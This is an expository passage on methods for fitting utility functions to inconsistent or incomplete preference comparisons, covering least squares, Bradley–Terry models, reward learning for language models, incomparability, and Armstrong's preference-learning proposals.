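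niplav compared least squares with the fewest-deletions method on graphs without strengths, measuring how often each keeps a person's largest consistent groups of preferences. On graphs of three options, least squares kept all of them and deletion kept 99.5%. On random graphs of seven options, the averages were 83% for least squares and 93% for deletion. Least squares also fails on the four-option example where deletion reversed P over Q. It gives Q 0.25, R and S 0, and P −0.25, which reverses the same comparison. niplav could not prove that least squares always keeps a group of options on top when the person prefers everything in it to everything outside, but found no exception among all graphs of up to five options or in random samples of up to thirteen.

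As with deletion, the weights can reflect confidence instead of strength. Jiang and colleagues set the weight of a pair to the number of people who compared it, and say that other choices are possible. Suppose A over B was only a first impression, so we give it a tenth of the weight of the others. The errors in the cycle become 7.5 on A over B and 0.75 on each of the other two. The utilities are then B 1.5, C 0.25, A 0 and D −1.75, so the other two preferences in the cycle keep their direction, and A over B, which had a strength of 6, is reversed. Armstrong's formula would instead give A over B the largest weight, because it has the largest strength.

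## Treating inconsistency as random error

Least squares divides a contradiction among the answers that caused it, regardless of why the person gave them. Statisticians often start by assuming that the person has a fixed utility for every option but judges it imperfectly, so each answer reflects a true preference plus random error. On this view, at least one of the answers A over B, B over C and C over A was a mistake, and the task is to estimate the true utilities from answers that contain errors.

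Least squares is a special case of this approach. If each stated strength is the true gap plus an independent, normally distributed error of the same typical size, the least-squares utilities are the ones that make the person's answers most probable. But most data record only which option someone chose, and for those statisticians usually use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

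### The Bradley–Terry model

The model makes the chance of choosing x over y depend only on the gap between their utilities:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

| Utility gap | Chance of choosing the better option |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Mistakes are therefore common between options of similar value and rare between options far apart. Rearranging the formula gives the gap as the logarithm of the odds, ln[P/(1 − P)]. Odds therefore multiply along a chain. If someone chooses A over B at odds of 3 to 1, and B over C at 3 to 1, then under this model they must choose A over C at 9 to 1.

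The model estimates how much better one option is than another from how often the person chooses it, so it doesn't use stated strengths, such as the 6 that the person gave to A over B.

### What maximum likelihood does with a cycle

Maximum likelihood means choosing the utilities under which the recorded answers are most probable. Suppose we put A one unit above B and B one unit above C. The model then gives the three answers in the cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) probabilities of 73%, 73% and 12%, so the chance of getting all three is about 6%. If A, B and C have equal utility, each answer has a probability of 50% and the chance of all three is 12.5%, the highest possible. The gaps around the cycle must add up to zero, so any change that makes one answer more probable makes at least one other less probable, and the chance of all three falls.

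D and E need a more general rule. At the maximum, each option's number of wins equals its expected number under the model. A beat B and lost to C, so it has one win, which is also the expected number from two even contests. C has two wins, one of them over D, which has none. At any finite utility, D would have some chance of beating C, so its expected number of wins would be above zero. Lowering D's utility therefore always improves the fit, and the estimate goes to minus infinity. The gap between E and F grows without limit for the same reason, and none of the answers determine where the pair stands relative to the other four jobs.

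For a fixed set of questions, the estimates depend only on these win counts. If the person had reversed the whole cycle, preferring B to A, C to B and A to C, each of the three jobs would have had the same number of wins and the fit would not have changed.

### Ford's condition and the effect of a prior

In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford Jr. proved that the model has a single finite solution if and only if, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, each group contains an option that the person has preferred at least once to an option in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this condition in terms of the comparison graph, where following the arrows must lead from any option to any other. The graph of the six jobs doesn't meet this condition, because no arrow leaves D or F and none enters E.

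*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that linking all the options is not enough. An interviewer can check Ford's condition only after the answers are in. The condition requires every option to lie on a cycle, so a person who never contradicts themselves fails it however many questions they answer. Two more answers, such as D over E and F over A, would make the six jobs pass, but only by completing a cycle through all six.

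In practice, the contradictions usually come from repeating questions. If someone chooses A over B nine times and B over A once, there are arrows in both directions between A and B. If those are the only data, the estimated utility gap is ln 9, or about 2.2.

When the condition fails, some estimates can still be useful. Butler and Whelan's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* uses the graph to work out the estimated probabilities, some of which are exactly 0 or 1. For the six jobs, the estimates are 50% for each pair in the cycle and 100% for C over D and for E over F, but there is no estimate for A against E.

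A prior removes the infinities. This is an assumption about the utilities that the analyst makes before seeing any answers. A common choice is that each utility comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which penalises extreme values. The most probable utilities for the six jobs are then:

| Job | Without a prior | With the prior |
|---|---|---|
| E | Infinitely far above F, otherwise undetermined | 0.34 |
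| C | Level with A and B | 0.25 |
| A | Level with B and C | 0.05 |
| B | Level with A and C | 0.05 |
| F | Infinitely far below E, otherwise undetermined | −0.34 |
| D | Minus infinity | −0.35 |

E now ranks first, although the person compared it only with F. This happens because the prior pulls the average of every linked class to zero, a rule Armstrong adopted explicitly. A looser prior, with a standard deviation of about 3, widens the gaps but doesn't change the order. An analyst who reports only the final column would present an assumption about E as a finding.

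### A neural network trained on noisy answers

In 2022 Jan Kirchner, then in the research programme AI Safety Camp, tested whether a neural network could recover a utility function from imperfect comparisons. The network took one option from a list and returned a number. He trained it on pairs of options with the Bradley–Terry formula, which AI developers also use to learn from human judgements.

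He started with simulated answers that followed a single order perfectly. After 20,000 training steps, the network matched almost all of them, and its utilities were roughly evenly spaced. The even spacing doesn't show how strong the preferences were, because the answers contained only an order. Consistent answers also fail Ford's condition, so the unscaled utilities have no finite best fit.

Then he reversed 10% of the answers at random, and the network still recovered the order. He reported no other noise level, but if errors are independent and equally likely for every pair, enough answers will reveal the order at any error rate below 50%, because the better option still wins more often than it loses. The answers won't reveal the sizes of the gaps between utilities, though. With 10% errors on every pair, the person chooses the best option over the second-best as often as over the worst,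 which Bradley–Terry utilities cannot reproduce.

In a last test, Kirchner joined two options in a loop, either the third and fourth or the third and seventh. The network still gave a reasonable order but put the utilities near the loop closer together. He found this promising, since options that people often confuse may well be close in value.

He also estimated that a person could sort 1,000 outcomes with as few as 3,000 comparisons, and 100,000 outcomes with 500,000. These figures are too low, apparently because he used base-10 logarithms. Each answer can at best halve the number of possible orders, so sorting 1,000 outcomes takes at least about 8,500 comparisons and sorting 100,000 takes about 1.5 million, even if the person never makes a mistake. His experiment did not measure how many comparisons the network needs, and he listed this as an open question.

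One reader asked why Kirchner needed a network when a table with one number per option would do, and Kirchner answered that a network can use similarities between options to score ones it has never seen. The same reader noted that some utility function always fits best, however inconsistent the answers, so getting one proves little. This reader found it "kind of scary" to approximate highly inconsistent preferences this way, and suggested that an AI might instead point out the contradictions and ask about them. Another reader pointed out that Hodge decomposition gives a unique answer by direct calculation.

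Kirchner proposed comparing the fit with a coin flip. For the cycle among the six jobs, the fit is no better than a coin flip, because the best utilities for A, B and C give each of the three answers a probability of 50%.

### Testing whether the inconsistency is noise

If random error is the only source of inconsistency, collecting more answers solves the problem. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) prove that an observer can recover a person's true preference from error-prone choices as the number of choices grows without bound. Their main condition is that whenever the person finds one option at least as good as another, there are options very close to those two between which the person has a strict preference. This rules out, for example, a person who is indifferent among all the options in some region.

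Collecting more answers does not remove a systematic cycle. Suppose the adviser chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the three log odds are utility differences around a loop, so they must add up to zero. Hers are ln 2 each and add up to 2.08. With 5 answers per pair, the sampling error of this sum is about 1.6, so chance could easily explain the cycle. The error falls to about 0.8 with 20 answers per pair and 0.4 with 80. With more answers, a noisy but consistent person's sum would shrink towards zero, while hers would settle at 2.08. For Tversky's first student, the sum around the loop of all five gambles is 7.7 with a sampling error of about 1.3, so chance can hardly explain it.

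A person can fail this test without having cyclic preferences. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, each 90% of the time, clearly prefers A to B to C. But their log odds do not add up, because the model requires odds of 81 to 1 for A over C and theirs are 9 to 1.

Several recent papers turn the idea into formal tests. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (2026) separates stated strengths into consistent and cyclic parts, as Hodge decomposition does, and tests whether the cyclic part is larger than error would explain. For the six jobs, the three errors around the cycle must add up to 9. If the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, their sum has a standard deviation of about 1.7σ, so a total of 9 would be within two standard deviations only if σ were at least 2.6, which is larger than four of the person's five stated strengths. But with one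 answer per question, we can't estimate σ separately. For recorded choices, *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) finds that testing the model takes roughly as much data as estimating its utilities, so an analyst with enough answers to fit the model usually has enough to test it.

Response times also help separate preference from noise, because people tend to decide faster when one option seems much better. *Identifying nontransitive preferences* combines response times with choice frequencies to do this. In two data sets, a substantial share of the violations of transitivity could not be explained by any model with transitive preferences and noisy choices.

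### Cycle sums in reward learning

AI developers use the Bradley–Terry model when they train language models on human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns a utility function that gives each response a single score. The comparisons come from many people, so they can contain majority cycles even if each person is consistent.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, calculate what such cycles cost. For three responses y₁, y₂ and y₃, they define the cycle sum

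C = W(y₁, y₂) + W(y₂, y₃) + W(y₃, y₁),

where W is the log odds that people prefer the first response to the second. If C is not zero, no set of scores can match all three pairs. Their example has the adviser's numbers, with three responses in place of her three meeting places, so C is again 2.08.

A reward model first converts each response into a list of features, called its representation, and can score two responses differently only if their features differ. Dong and colleagues split the model's excess loss, meaning how much worse it predicts people's choices than the true probabilities would, into two parts:

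- The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as identical.
- The agreement cost comes from preferences that no single score can match, among the responses that the model does tell apart.

They prove that the agreement cost is at least

(1/18) × the average of κC²,

where the average runs over three responses drawn at random, and κ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) among their three pairs. The bound covers rewards whose predicted probabilities are no more lopsided than the real ones. In the example, if the three responses are equally common, it gives 0.012. The best possible reward scores all three equally and has a cost of 0.038, so the bound captures about a third of the cost. No amount of extra data lowers either number.

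A richer representation reduces the embedding loss, but it can expose new cycles and raise the agreement cost. In experiments on simulated data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgements of chatbot conversations, Dong and colleagues found that the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added detail. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail, which they take as a sign that a representation can be too rich.

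That conclusion is doubtful. If a richer representation keeps all the features of a simpler one, the model can ignore the extra detail and give the same scores, so its best possible loss cannot be higher. In the three-response example, a model that cannot tell y₁ from y₃ also has a loss of 0.038, all of it embedding loss. An intermediate minimum must therefore come from something else, such as a fitting procedure that stopped before reaching the best scores. The loss does have a floor, but making the representation coarser only moves loss from one part to the other.

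Cycle sums can also differ from zero when a person has a clear order but pays more attention to some comparisons than others. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores can then reverse the ranking the person would give on reflection. Suppose someone's considered utilities are 2.2 for W, 2 for X and 0 for Y. With full attention, they would choose W over X 55% of the time, X over Y 88% and W over Y 90%. If they barely look at the comparison between W and Y, they might choose W over Y only 55% of the time. If they are asked about each pair equally often, they then choose X more often overall than W, so the model ranks X first, even though they still choose W over X 55% of the time.

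Some systematic errors do not show up in the cycle sums. A person who isn't paying attention may choose a default, such as the more familiar option. If the effect of the default is consistent across options, the model fits perfectly, but the reward it learns includes that effect. The same paper shows that, without further assumptions, changing the reward model's form cannot fix this, because many combinations of reward, attention and default explain the same choices.

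Other researchers no longer require a single score. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains language models with a preference model that keeps several dimensions of preference and can represent cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) proposes modelling the transitive and cyclic parts of preferences separately. It notes that earlier models that evaluated every pair of responses directly needed a lot of computation, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses.

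### Models that drop the single true utility

Chau and colleagues take a similar step for general preference data. In their model, the chance of choosing x over y still depends on a gap g(x, y), but the gap only has to change sign when x and y swap places, so it need not be the difference between two utilities. They learn g with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth function and estimates its uncertainty at each point.

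In their simulations, 30 options each had five features and belonged to a hidden group. Each pair of groups had its own utility function for comparing options, much as the employer switches between experience and IQ. The researchers trained each model on 70% of the comparisons and tested it on the rest, with one, two or five groups. As the number of groups grew, the single-utility model's accuracy fell sharply, while their model's stayed fairly stable. With one group and few comparisons, the single-utility model did better, so the extra flexibility reduces accuracy when data is scarce.

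Their tests on real data say little about people's preferences, because none of the four data sets recorded any:

| Data | Single-utility model | Chau and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| Contests between chameleons | 51% | 78% |
| Contests between lizards | 80% | 83% |
| American football games | 51% | 59% |
| Citations between papers | 66% | 74% |

The difference for lizards was not statistically significant, and for football a simple logistic regression beat both models with 65%.

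*Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga, 2023) explains inconsistency by suggesting that a person may have several utilities at once, such as a laptop's speed and its weight. The model lets the person keep more than one option from a set. It assumes the person rejects an option only if another is better on every utility, and it estimates the number of utilities.

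They reused the simulation with hidden groups and let the simulated person answer "both" when the utilities disagreed. With two groups, and therefore three utilities, their model predicted answers more accurately than models trained on forced choices. They conclude that letting people call two options incomparable is better than making them choose. The idea is plausible, but the accuracy scores are weak evidence for it. Three independent utilities agree about a pair only a quarter of the time, so always predicting "both" would be right about 75% of the time, while guessing a forced choice is right only half the time. Their real data came from five benchmark data sets for predicting several outcomes at once. They treated the three outcomes in each as the utilities, so these tests did not involve anyone's actual choices either.

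Language models may have several orderings too. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) replaces the usual assumption of noise around one order with a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models, each with its own consistent order. It found that a model's overall preferences often hid such a mixture. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, which ask whom a self-driving car should spare, models that disagreed overall could still share some of the underlying orders. As with the adviser, averaging would hide the separate orders.

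Learning several utilities does not settle how to trade them off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) simulates a robot that learns a person's two hidden utilities from choices among numbered options. The person picks 6.8 over 2.8, because it is better on both utilities, but keeps both 5.2 and 6.8, because each is better on one. The robot learns only how each utility ranks the options, since stretching either scale leads to the same choices. It can therefore learn to rule out 2.8, but not which of 5.2 and 6.8 to prefer.

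## Filling in the comparisons nobody made

None of the repairs so far ranks E and F against the other four jobs without an added assumption. A complete ranking of all six therefore requires adding comparisons the person never made. How reasonable it is to add them depends partly on why they are missing.

### Questions never asked and options that resist ranking

The six-job graph has no arrow between A and E because the interviewer never raised that pair, and one more question might settle it. But people sometimes think hard about two options and conclude that neither is better and that they are not equally good either. This is incomparability, and asking again will not remove it. (Many philosophers call it incommensurability and keep "incomparable" for options with no positive relation of any kind between them.)

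Incomparability looks like indifference at first, since in both cases the person prefers neither option. Philosophers tell the two apart by improving one option slightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example from Joseph Raz, who imagines a choice between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Ruth Chang, who named this the small-improvement argument, uses a career in corporate law (L) and one in philosophy (P). Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

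1. The person prefers neither L to P nor P to L.
2. The person prefers L+, the same legal career with an extra $1,000, to L.
3. The person still does not prefer L+ to P.
4. If L and P were equally good, anything better than L would also be better than P, by transitivity. The person would then prefer L+ to P.
5. That contradicts step 3, so L and P are not equally good.

Someone who was indifferent between the two careers would choose law for an extra $1,000. The raise has to be small, because a large enough one would persuade almost anyone to choose law. The size of the raise needed is a rough measure of how far the two careers are from being comparable.

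Many questionnaires don't let people say that two options are incomparable. A person who finds L and P incomparable will probably tick "equal", and do the same for L+ and P. If they also say that L+ beats L by 1, the strengths around the loop add up to 1 instead of 0, so no utility function fits exactly. This contradiction arises because the questionnaire recorded a missing preference as "equal". Least squares then puts P a third of a point above L and a third below L+. Such contradictions may be common, since Raleigh cites a 2016 experiment by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that most people's answers in these cases violate transitivity.

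Raleigh objects that someone who insists preferences are complete can accept steps 1 to 3, conclude that L and P must be equally good, and reject transitivity. The test therefore shows incomparability only to people who already trust transitivity more than completeness. The dispute matters less for anyone fitting a utility function, because a utility function needs both properties and these preferences lack at least one.

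Others deny that the person has found real incomparability. One career may be better without the person knowing enough to tell which. Or "better" may be vague, as "bald" is, so that there is no fact about which career is better. Chang thinks the two careers can be compared by a fourth relation, being "on a par". She imagines making one option gradually worse until it is plainly inferior to the other. If one small change of a single kind cannot turn comparable options into incomparable ones, the original pair must also have been comparable. The argument is weakest in its assumption about small changes, which resembles the premise that removing one grain never stops a heap of sand from being a heap. Chang (2012) also argues in *Are Hard Choices Cases of Incomparability?* that a choice is justified only if some comparison between the options supports it, so if the options in hard choices were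 incomparable, no choice between them would be justified.

The right response depends on the explanation. If the person lacks information, they can find it. But if the careers are on a par, or "better" is vague, more information about salaries and working hours may never produce a ranking, and any ranking an analyst records would be the analyst's invention.

### Every partial order has a completion

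A partial order is a transitive preference relation that has no cycles but may leave some pairs unranked. In 1930, the mathematician Edward Szpilrajn proved that every partial order can be extended to a complete one, which ranks every pair and keeps all the existing preferences.

With finitely many options the proof is short. Take any unranked pair, *x* and *y*, and declare *x* better. Transitivity then requires that *x* and everything better than *x* rank above *y* and everything worse than *y*. This cannot create a cycle, because a cycle would require a chain of preferences already leading from *y* to *x*, and the pair was unranked. Repeat until every pair is ranked. For infinitely many options the proof relies on a form of the axiom of choice, so it shows that a complete order exists without describing one.

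The theorem gives no reason to prefer one completion to another. Its proof works just as well if we declare *y* better, so for every unranked pair, some completions rank it one way and some the other. If we drop the preference for C over A from the six-job example, the remaining comparisons form a partial order with the 15 strict completions counted earlier. E comes first in five of them, and F beats D in ten. If we allow ties between the two groups, there are 41 completions.

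One response is to treat all the ways of completing a person's preferences as equally likely. Ha and colleagues do this to measure how much two people's tastes differ. They take the probability that the two disagree about a randomly chosen pair of options, averaged over all completions of each person's preferences. Because the number of completions can be enormous, they estimate the average from random samples. Two people who gave identical partial answers still have a nonzero distance between them, which is sensible because their full preferences may differ.

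Treating all completions as equally likely is less convincing as a way to rank one person's options. E beats B in 9 of the 15 completions. But if the interviewer had never mentioned F, there would be only five completions, and E would beat B in two. Learning that E is better than F gives no information about B, yet it raises the probability that E beats B from 40% to 60%.

### Giving every linked class the same average

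Armstrong's rule in *Toy model piece #5* is simpler. It shifts each linked class up or down until all the classes have the same average utility. With equal-weight least squares, the first four jobs have utilities of 3, 0, 1 and −1, an average of 0.75. Subtracting 0.75 from each, and centring E and F on zero, gives the middle column of this table:

| Job | Six jobs | After adding G |
|---|---|---|
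| A | 2.25 | 4.6 |
| E | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.25 | 2.6 |
| F | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.75 | 1.6 |
| D | −1.75 | 0.6 |
| G | – | −9.4 |

When a reader asked why the averages should be equal, Armstrong replied that he had no information to distinguish the classes. He also mentioned how the result behaves when added to a utility function that does distinguish them. Presumably he meant that if each class averages zero, the result adds nothing to the gap between classes, so the other function alone can set that gap.

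The last column shows the result of adding a terrible job, G, which the person says is worse than D by 10. G lowers the average of its class, so the rule raises the whole class by 2.35 to compensate. E falls from second place to fifth, below C, B and D, although the person has made no new comparisons among these four jobs. In general, adding an option that lies *d* below the average of a class of *k* options raises the others by *d*/(*k* + 1).

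Adding an option that isn't extreme can also change the ranking. Suppose D is available on two floors of the same building and the person calls the two equal. Listing both lowers the class average from 0.75 to 0.4, and C moves above E. A reader of one of Armstrong's earlier posts used a different formula to show that near-copies of one outcome could reverse the order of two others. Armstrong replied that trivial distinctions belong in a separate partial preference with a very low weight. A low weight makes the gaps between the copies tiny, but each copy still counts as a full option in the average.

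Matching the medians of the classes would reduce G's influence, and matching their best options would remove it but also give E the same utility as A. Nothing in the person's answers supports any of these rules over the others.

Another commenter raised a more serious objection. Someone might prefer more social connection when everyone has enough food, water and shelter, and prefer a country with a good safety net if they lived in extreme poverty. These preferences concern different worlds, so they form separate classes, and the rule gives both classes the same average. Poverty with a safety net then ranks above plenty with little social connection. Armstrong replied that the person should add a third preference, that extreme poverty is worse than having one's needs met. That would fix this case, because a single comparison with a strength links the classes. But somebody has to notice that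 the comparison is missing, and people are least likely to state preferences that seem obvious.

Armstrong reports a failure of the same kind in *Full toy model for preference learning*. His imaginary robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs from a conveyor belt. It dislikes each step an object takes along the belt, including the last one, which carries the object out of the room. For cubes, it also prefers the floor to the belt with strength 2, and this preference links the floor and the belt. Its preferences about eggs are weaker by 3, so for eggs the floor preference disappears and the belt becomes a separate class, with no comparison linking it to the floor.

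| Where the egg is | Value by common sense | Value by the equal-average rule |
|---|---|---|
| On the floor | 0 | 0 |
| First position on the belt | 0 | 2 |
| Second | −1 | 1 |
| Third | −2 | 0 |
| Fourth | −3 | −1 |
| Out of the room | −4 | −2 |

An egg that has just arrived on the belt now has a higher value than an egg safely on the floor, and the penalty for losing an egg is half what it should be. Armstrong calls these values "very odd", and the robot's higher-order preferences later remove them.

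His formula also creates such gaps easily, because it gives no weight to a comparison of strength 0. If someone decides after careful thought that two options are exactly equal, the formula treats them as if they had never been compared.

### Generalising from similar options

Descriptions of the options can often fill in missing comparisons. Suppose jobs A, C, B and D pay $60,000, $50,000, $45,000 and $40,000. The least-squares gaps between them then equal one point of utility for every $5,000. If E pays $55,000 and F pays $50,000, the person's gap of 1 between them fits the same rule, and E belongs halfway between A and C. Kirchner's network and the Gaussian processes that Benavoli and colleagues use apply this idea more flexibly. They assume that options with similar features have similar utilities.

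This works only for features that vary within the classes. If E and F are both remote jobs and the other four are office jobs, then no recorded comparison is between a remote job and an office job. Adding 10 points to every remote job would not change any of the fitted gaps. The pay rule places E correctly only if remote work makes no difference to the person, and we cannot confirm this from the data.

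Reward models for language models have the same problem on a large scale, because people usually compare two responses to the same prompt. The responses to each prompt then form at best one linked class, separate from those for other prompts, so a data set with 10,000 prompts leaves at least 9,999 offsets undetermined. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same prompt-dependent amount to both responses' scores leaves the predicted preference unchanged. It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, instead of treating its scores as absolute utilities.

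*Poolwise* (2026) works out what follows for comparisons between prompts. Let r(x, y) be the reward for response *y* to prompt *x*, and let c(x) be any function of the prompt. The new reward

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

has the same Bradley–Terry loss as *r*, the same accuracy on pairs and the same ranking of the responses to each prompt. Yet the share of the variation in scores that lies between prompts, instead of between responses to one prompt, can be anything from 0 up to almost 100%, depending on *c*. For example, if the scores for each prompt have a variance of 1 and the prompts' averages have a variance of 3, the share is 75%. Raising the second variance to 99 makes it 99%, and no pairwise test would notice.

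The offsets do no harm when a system only chooses among responses to one prompt. They matter when someone ranks responses to different prompts together, for instance to pick the best thousand answers in a data set for further training. The model still scores each answer, but how the scores compare across prompts depends on how the network happened to generalise. Training on numerical ratings constrains the offsets, because the loss penalises any shift away from the average rating for a prompt. But the developer then has to trust that a 7 for a poem and a 7 for a computer program mean the same thing.

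Missing comparisons can also be guessed from other people's preferences. Ha and colleagues propose a system that asks a new user a few questions, finds the earlier user whose preferences are closest, and starts from that person's preferences. They had already built a film recommender, DIVA, on their measure of distance, and it gave more accurate recommendations than one based on the usual correlation measure. The approach suits films, where users can easily correct a bad guess, but it is riskier for jobs. Two people may agree about A, B, C and D and still disagree about E, especially if E differs from the others in a way they never had to discuss.

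### Asking more questions

The surest way to learn how E compares with the other jobs is to ask, and some questions rule out many more orders than others. Suppose the interviewer discards the preference for C over A and wants a complete order, but the person won't say how strong their preferences are. Comparing E with D would probably eliminate only one of the 15 orders, but comparing E with B would leave either nine or six. No question divides the orders more evenly, so at least nine may remain whichever question comes first. Three more two-way answers can distinguish at most eight orders, so the interviewer may need five questions in all. Five are enough if the interviewer starts with E and B, asks about E and A next, and then finds F's place.

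One comparison with a stated strength would fix the offset, but the result would still depend on how the analyst repaired the cycle. Suppose the person says that E is better than D by 7. Deleting the preference for C over A puts A 10 above D, so A beats E by 3. Least squares puts A only 4 above D, so E beats A by 3. If the interviewer wants to know whether E is better than A, it's safer to ask directly.

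That question may be the only one needed. If the person just wants the best job, and A is the best of the first four, then only A or E can be the best overall. The person has to say which of the two they prefer, but not how strongly, and F's place in the order doesn't matter. This takes fewer questions than completing the order first and then picking the top job.

Extra questions can be less informative than they look, because a person may answer them by combining earlier answers. Armstrong's robot, for example, compares a red cube in its proper bin with one on the belt by comparing the bin with the floor and then the floor with the belt. An answer made this way automatically agrees with the earlier ones, so it adds a redundant equation without testing the person's consistency. Questions that join two classes are less likely to have this problem, because no chain of recorded answers links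 the classes.

Elicitation takes time and can create preferences the person didn't have. If the person finds E and A incomparable and the interviewer insists on a choice, the interviewer will record a definite preference that might have gone the other way on another day. An interviewer can guard against this by accepting "I can't rank these" as an answer, then slightly improving one of the options and asking again. If the person now prefers the improved option, the two were probably close to equal. If the person still can't rank them, further questions about that pair are unlikely to help.

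### Keeping every utility function that fits

The remaining approach is to leave the gap open. The economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok showed in 2004 how to do this for preferences over gambles that satisfy the usual axioms except completeness. A set of utility functions represents such preferences, in place of a single one. One gamble is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. For a fixed list of jobs, the same idea reads

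x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every *u* in the set.

For the six jobs, the set could contain every least-squares solution: A at 3, C at 1, B at 0, D at −1, F at any number *t* and E at *t* + 1. These functions all rank A above C, C above B, B above D, and E above F, but they differ on the eight pairs that match one of the first four jobs with E or F. Someone who acts only on the shared rankings will turn down B, C, D and F when all six jobs are available, without assuming anything about the offset, but will have no basis for choosing between A and E.

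A set of utility functions like this can also reproduce the small-improvement pattern, which no single utility function can. Suppose further questions show that E lies somewhere between 2 and 4 on this scale. With A at 3, A has the higher utility under some functions and E under others. Raising A by half a point improves it under every function, but E is still higher under some. A is better than E under every function only if it is raised by more than 1 point.

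Benavoli and colleagues use a set of utility functions to represent both people whose utility function is unknown and people with conflicting criteria. The mathematics is the same, but asking someone to compare two options can shrink the set only when the utility function is unknown. An analyst who stores only the set can't tell which pairs are worth asking about.

The main drawback is indecision. How much the functions agree on depends on which ones the analyst includes. If the set contains the 90 orderings that violate only one of the person's comparisons, the rule rejects only D and F. Adding one implausible function can remove a verdict that all the others share. A recommender system that should show three films out of thousands gets little help from a method that rules out only a few. When the functions disagree, the person must still do something, such as staying put, asking for help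 or, with gambles, choosing the option whose worst expected utility is highest.

Treating every unranked option as acceptable can also lead a person to lose by their own standards. Suppose someone has job A with a small raise, and all their utility functions rank it above A without the raise. They are offered job E, and they accept because the functions disagree about whether E is better. They are then offered A without the raise, and they accept for the same reason. They now have a job that every one of their functions ranks below the one they started with. They can avoid this by refusing any swap on which the functions disagree, but that favors whatever job they started in. Or they can refuse any job that all the functions rank below one they have given up, but then their choice between E and A depends on their history as well as on the two jobs.

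## Letting a person's own judgements decide which comparisons count

Every repair so far has required a decision that the person's answers didn't settle, such as which comparison in the cycle to drop, how much weight to give each one, or where to put E and F. Stuart Armstrong's 2019 procedure leaves as many of these decisions as possible to the person. People have views about their own preferences, such as wanting to care less about status, and Armstrong uses these views to raise or lower the weight of each comparison. He looks for them in the person's thinking rather than in more choices because of a result showing how little a person's choices can reveal.

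### Why behaviour does not separate preferences from mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer what an agent wants from what it does, and to do this they have to assume something about how well the agent pursues its goals. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn without knowing how well the agent does so. They model a person as a reward function *R*, which records what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to recover both *p* and *R*.

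Many different pairs produce the same behaviour. If someone takes job C over job A every time, at least three explanations fit:

- They prefer C and choose well.
- They prefer A and always take the option they like less.
- They do not care, and take C out of habit.

The perverse explanation always fits a person's behaviour. Let −p be the planner that, given any reward, does what p would do given the opposite reward. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so a person who wanted the opposite things and pursued them in the opposite way would behave identically.

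Preferring the simplest explanation, as in Occam's razor, does little to rule out the perverse explanation, because reversing two signs takes only a few extra symbols. It also cannot rule out the explanation that the person wants to do exactly what they do and does it perfectly, which treats every slip as something they wanted. That explanation needs only a description of the behaviour plus a short fixed statement. The true account of the person's wants and biases must also contain enough information to produce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter.

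One more answer would fill the missing offset between E and D, but further choices cannot fill this gap, because they fit all the rival explanations equally well. Answering a question is behaviour too, so asking "did you mean that?" helps only if the observer assumes something about when people answer truthfully.

Armstrong (2021) argues in *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* that a person's preferences and biases together carry more information than their behaviour. In the model, someone bids for milk and dark chocolate in an auction where the best strategy is to bid what each is worth to them. A bias can make the bidder swap the two bids, so someone who prefers milk and has no bias bids exactly like someone who prefers dark and has the bias. The two preferences, each with or without the bias, make four kinds of bidder but only two patterns of bids.

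### Judgements inside a mental model

An observer therefore needs an assumption about which features of a person count as preferences. Armstrong assumes they are the judgements a person makes inside their own mental models. For example, someone who avoids an alley because they picture being mugged there has judged one imagined situation worse than another. Judgements like this, each comparing situations in a single respect, are the partial preferences that his least-squares formula combines. This definition avoids Mindermann and Armstrong's result because two people can behave identically while picturing and judging different things. Armstrong accepts that it is a choice of definition, and no fact about the brain requires it.

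His post *One-step hypothetical preferences* gives a formal version. A mental model contains a number of properties, such as whether X is sleeping with Y and whether their friend Z believes it. A state fixes some of these properties and leaves the rest open. A judgement *J* assigns a number to some pairs of states, with

J(S₁, S₂) = −J(S₂, S₁).

The sign of *J* shows which of two states the person prefers, and its size shows how strongly. A person who values honesty might judge the affair worse if Z believes a lie about it. *J* has no value for most pairs of states, because people consider very few states at a time.

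These symbols must also refer to something in the world. Armstrong proposes to test this by prediction. For example, a variable in someone's head stands for wealth if knowing it helps predict how wealthy they are. Nobody can yet read such variables from a brain, so in practice an observer would use what people say in situations where they are likely to be honest.

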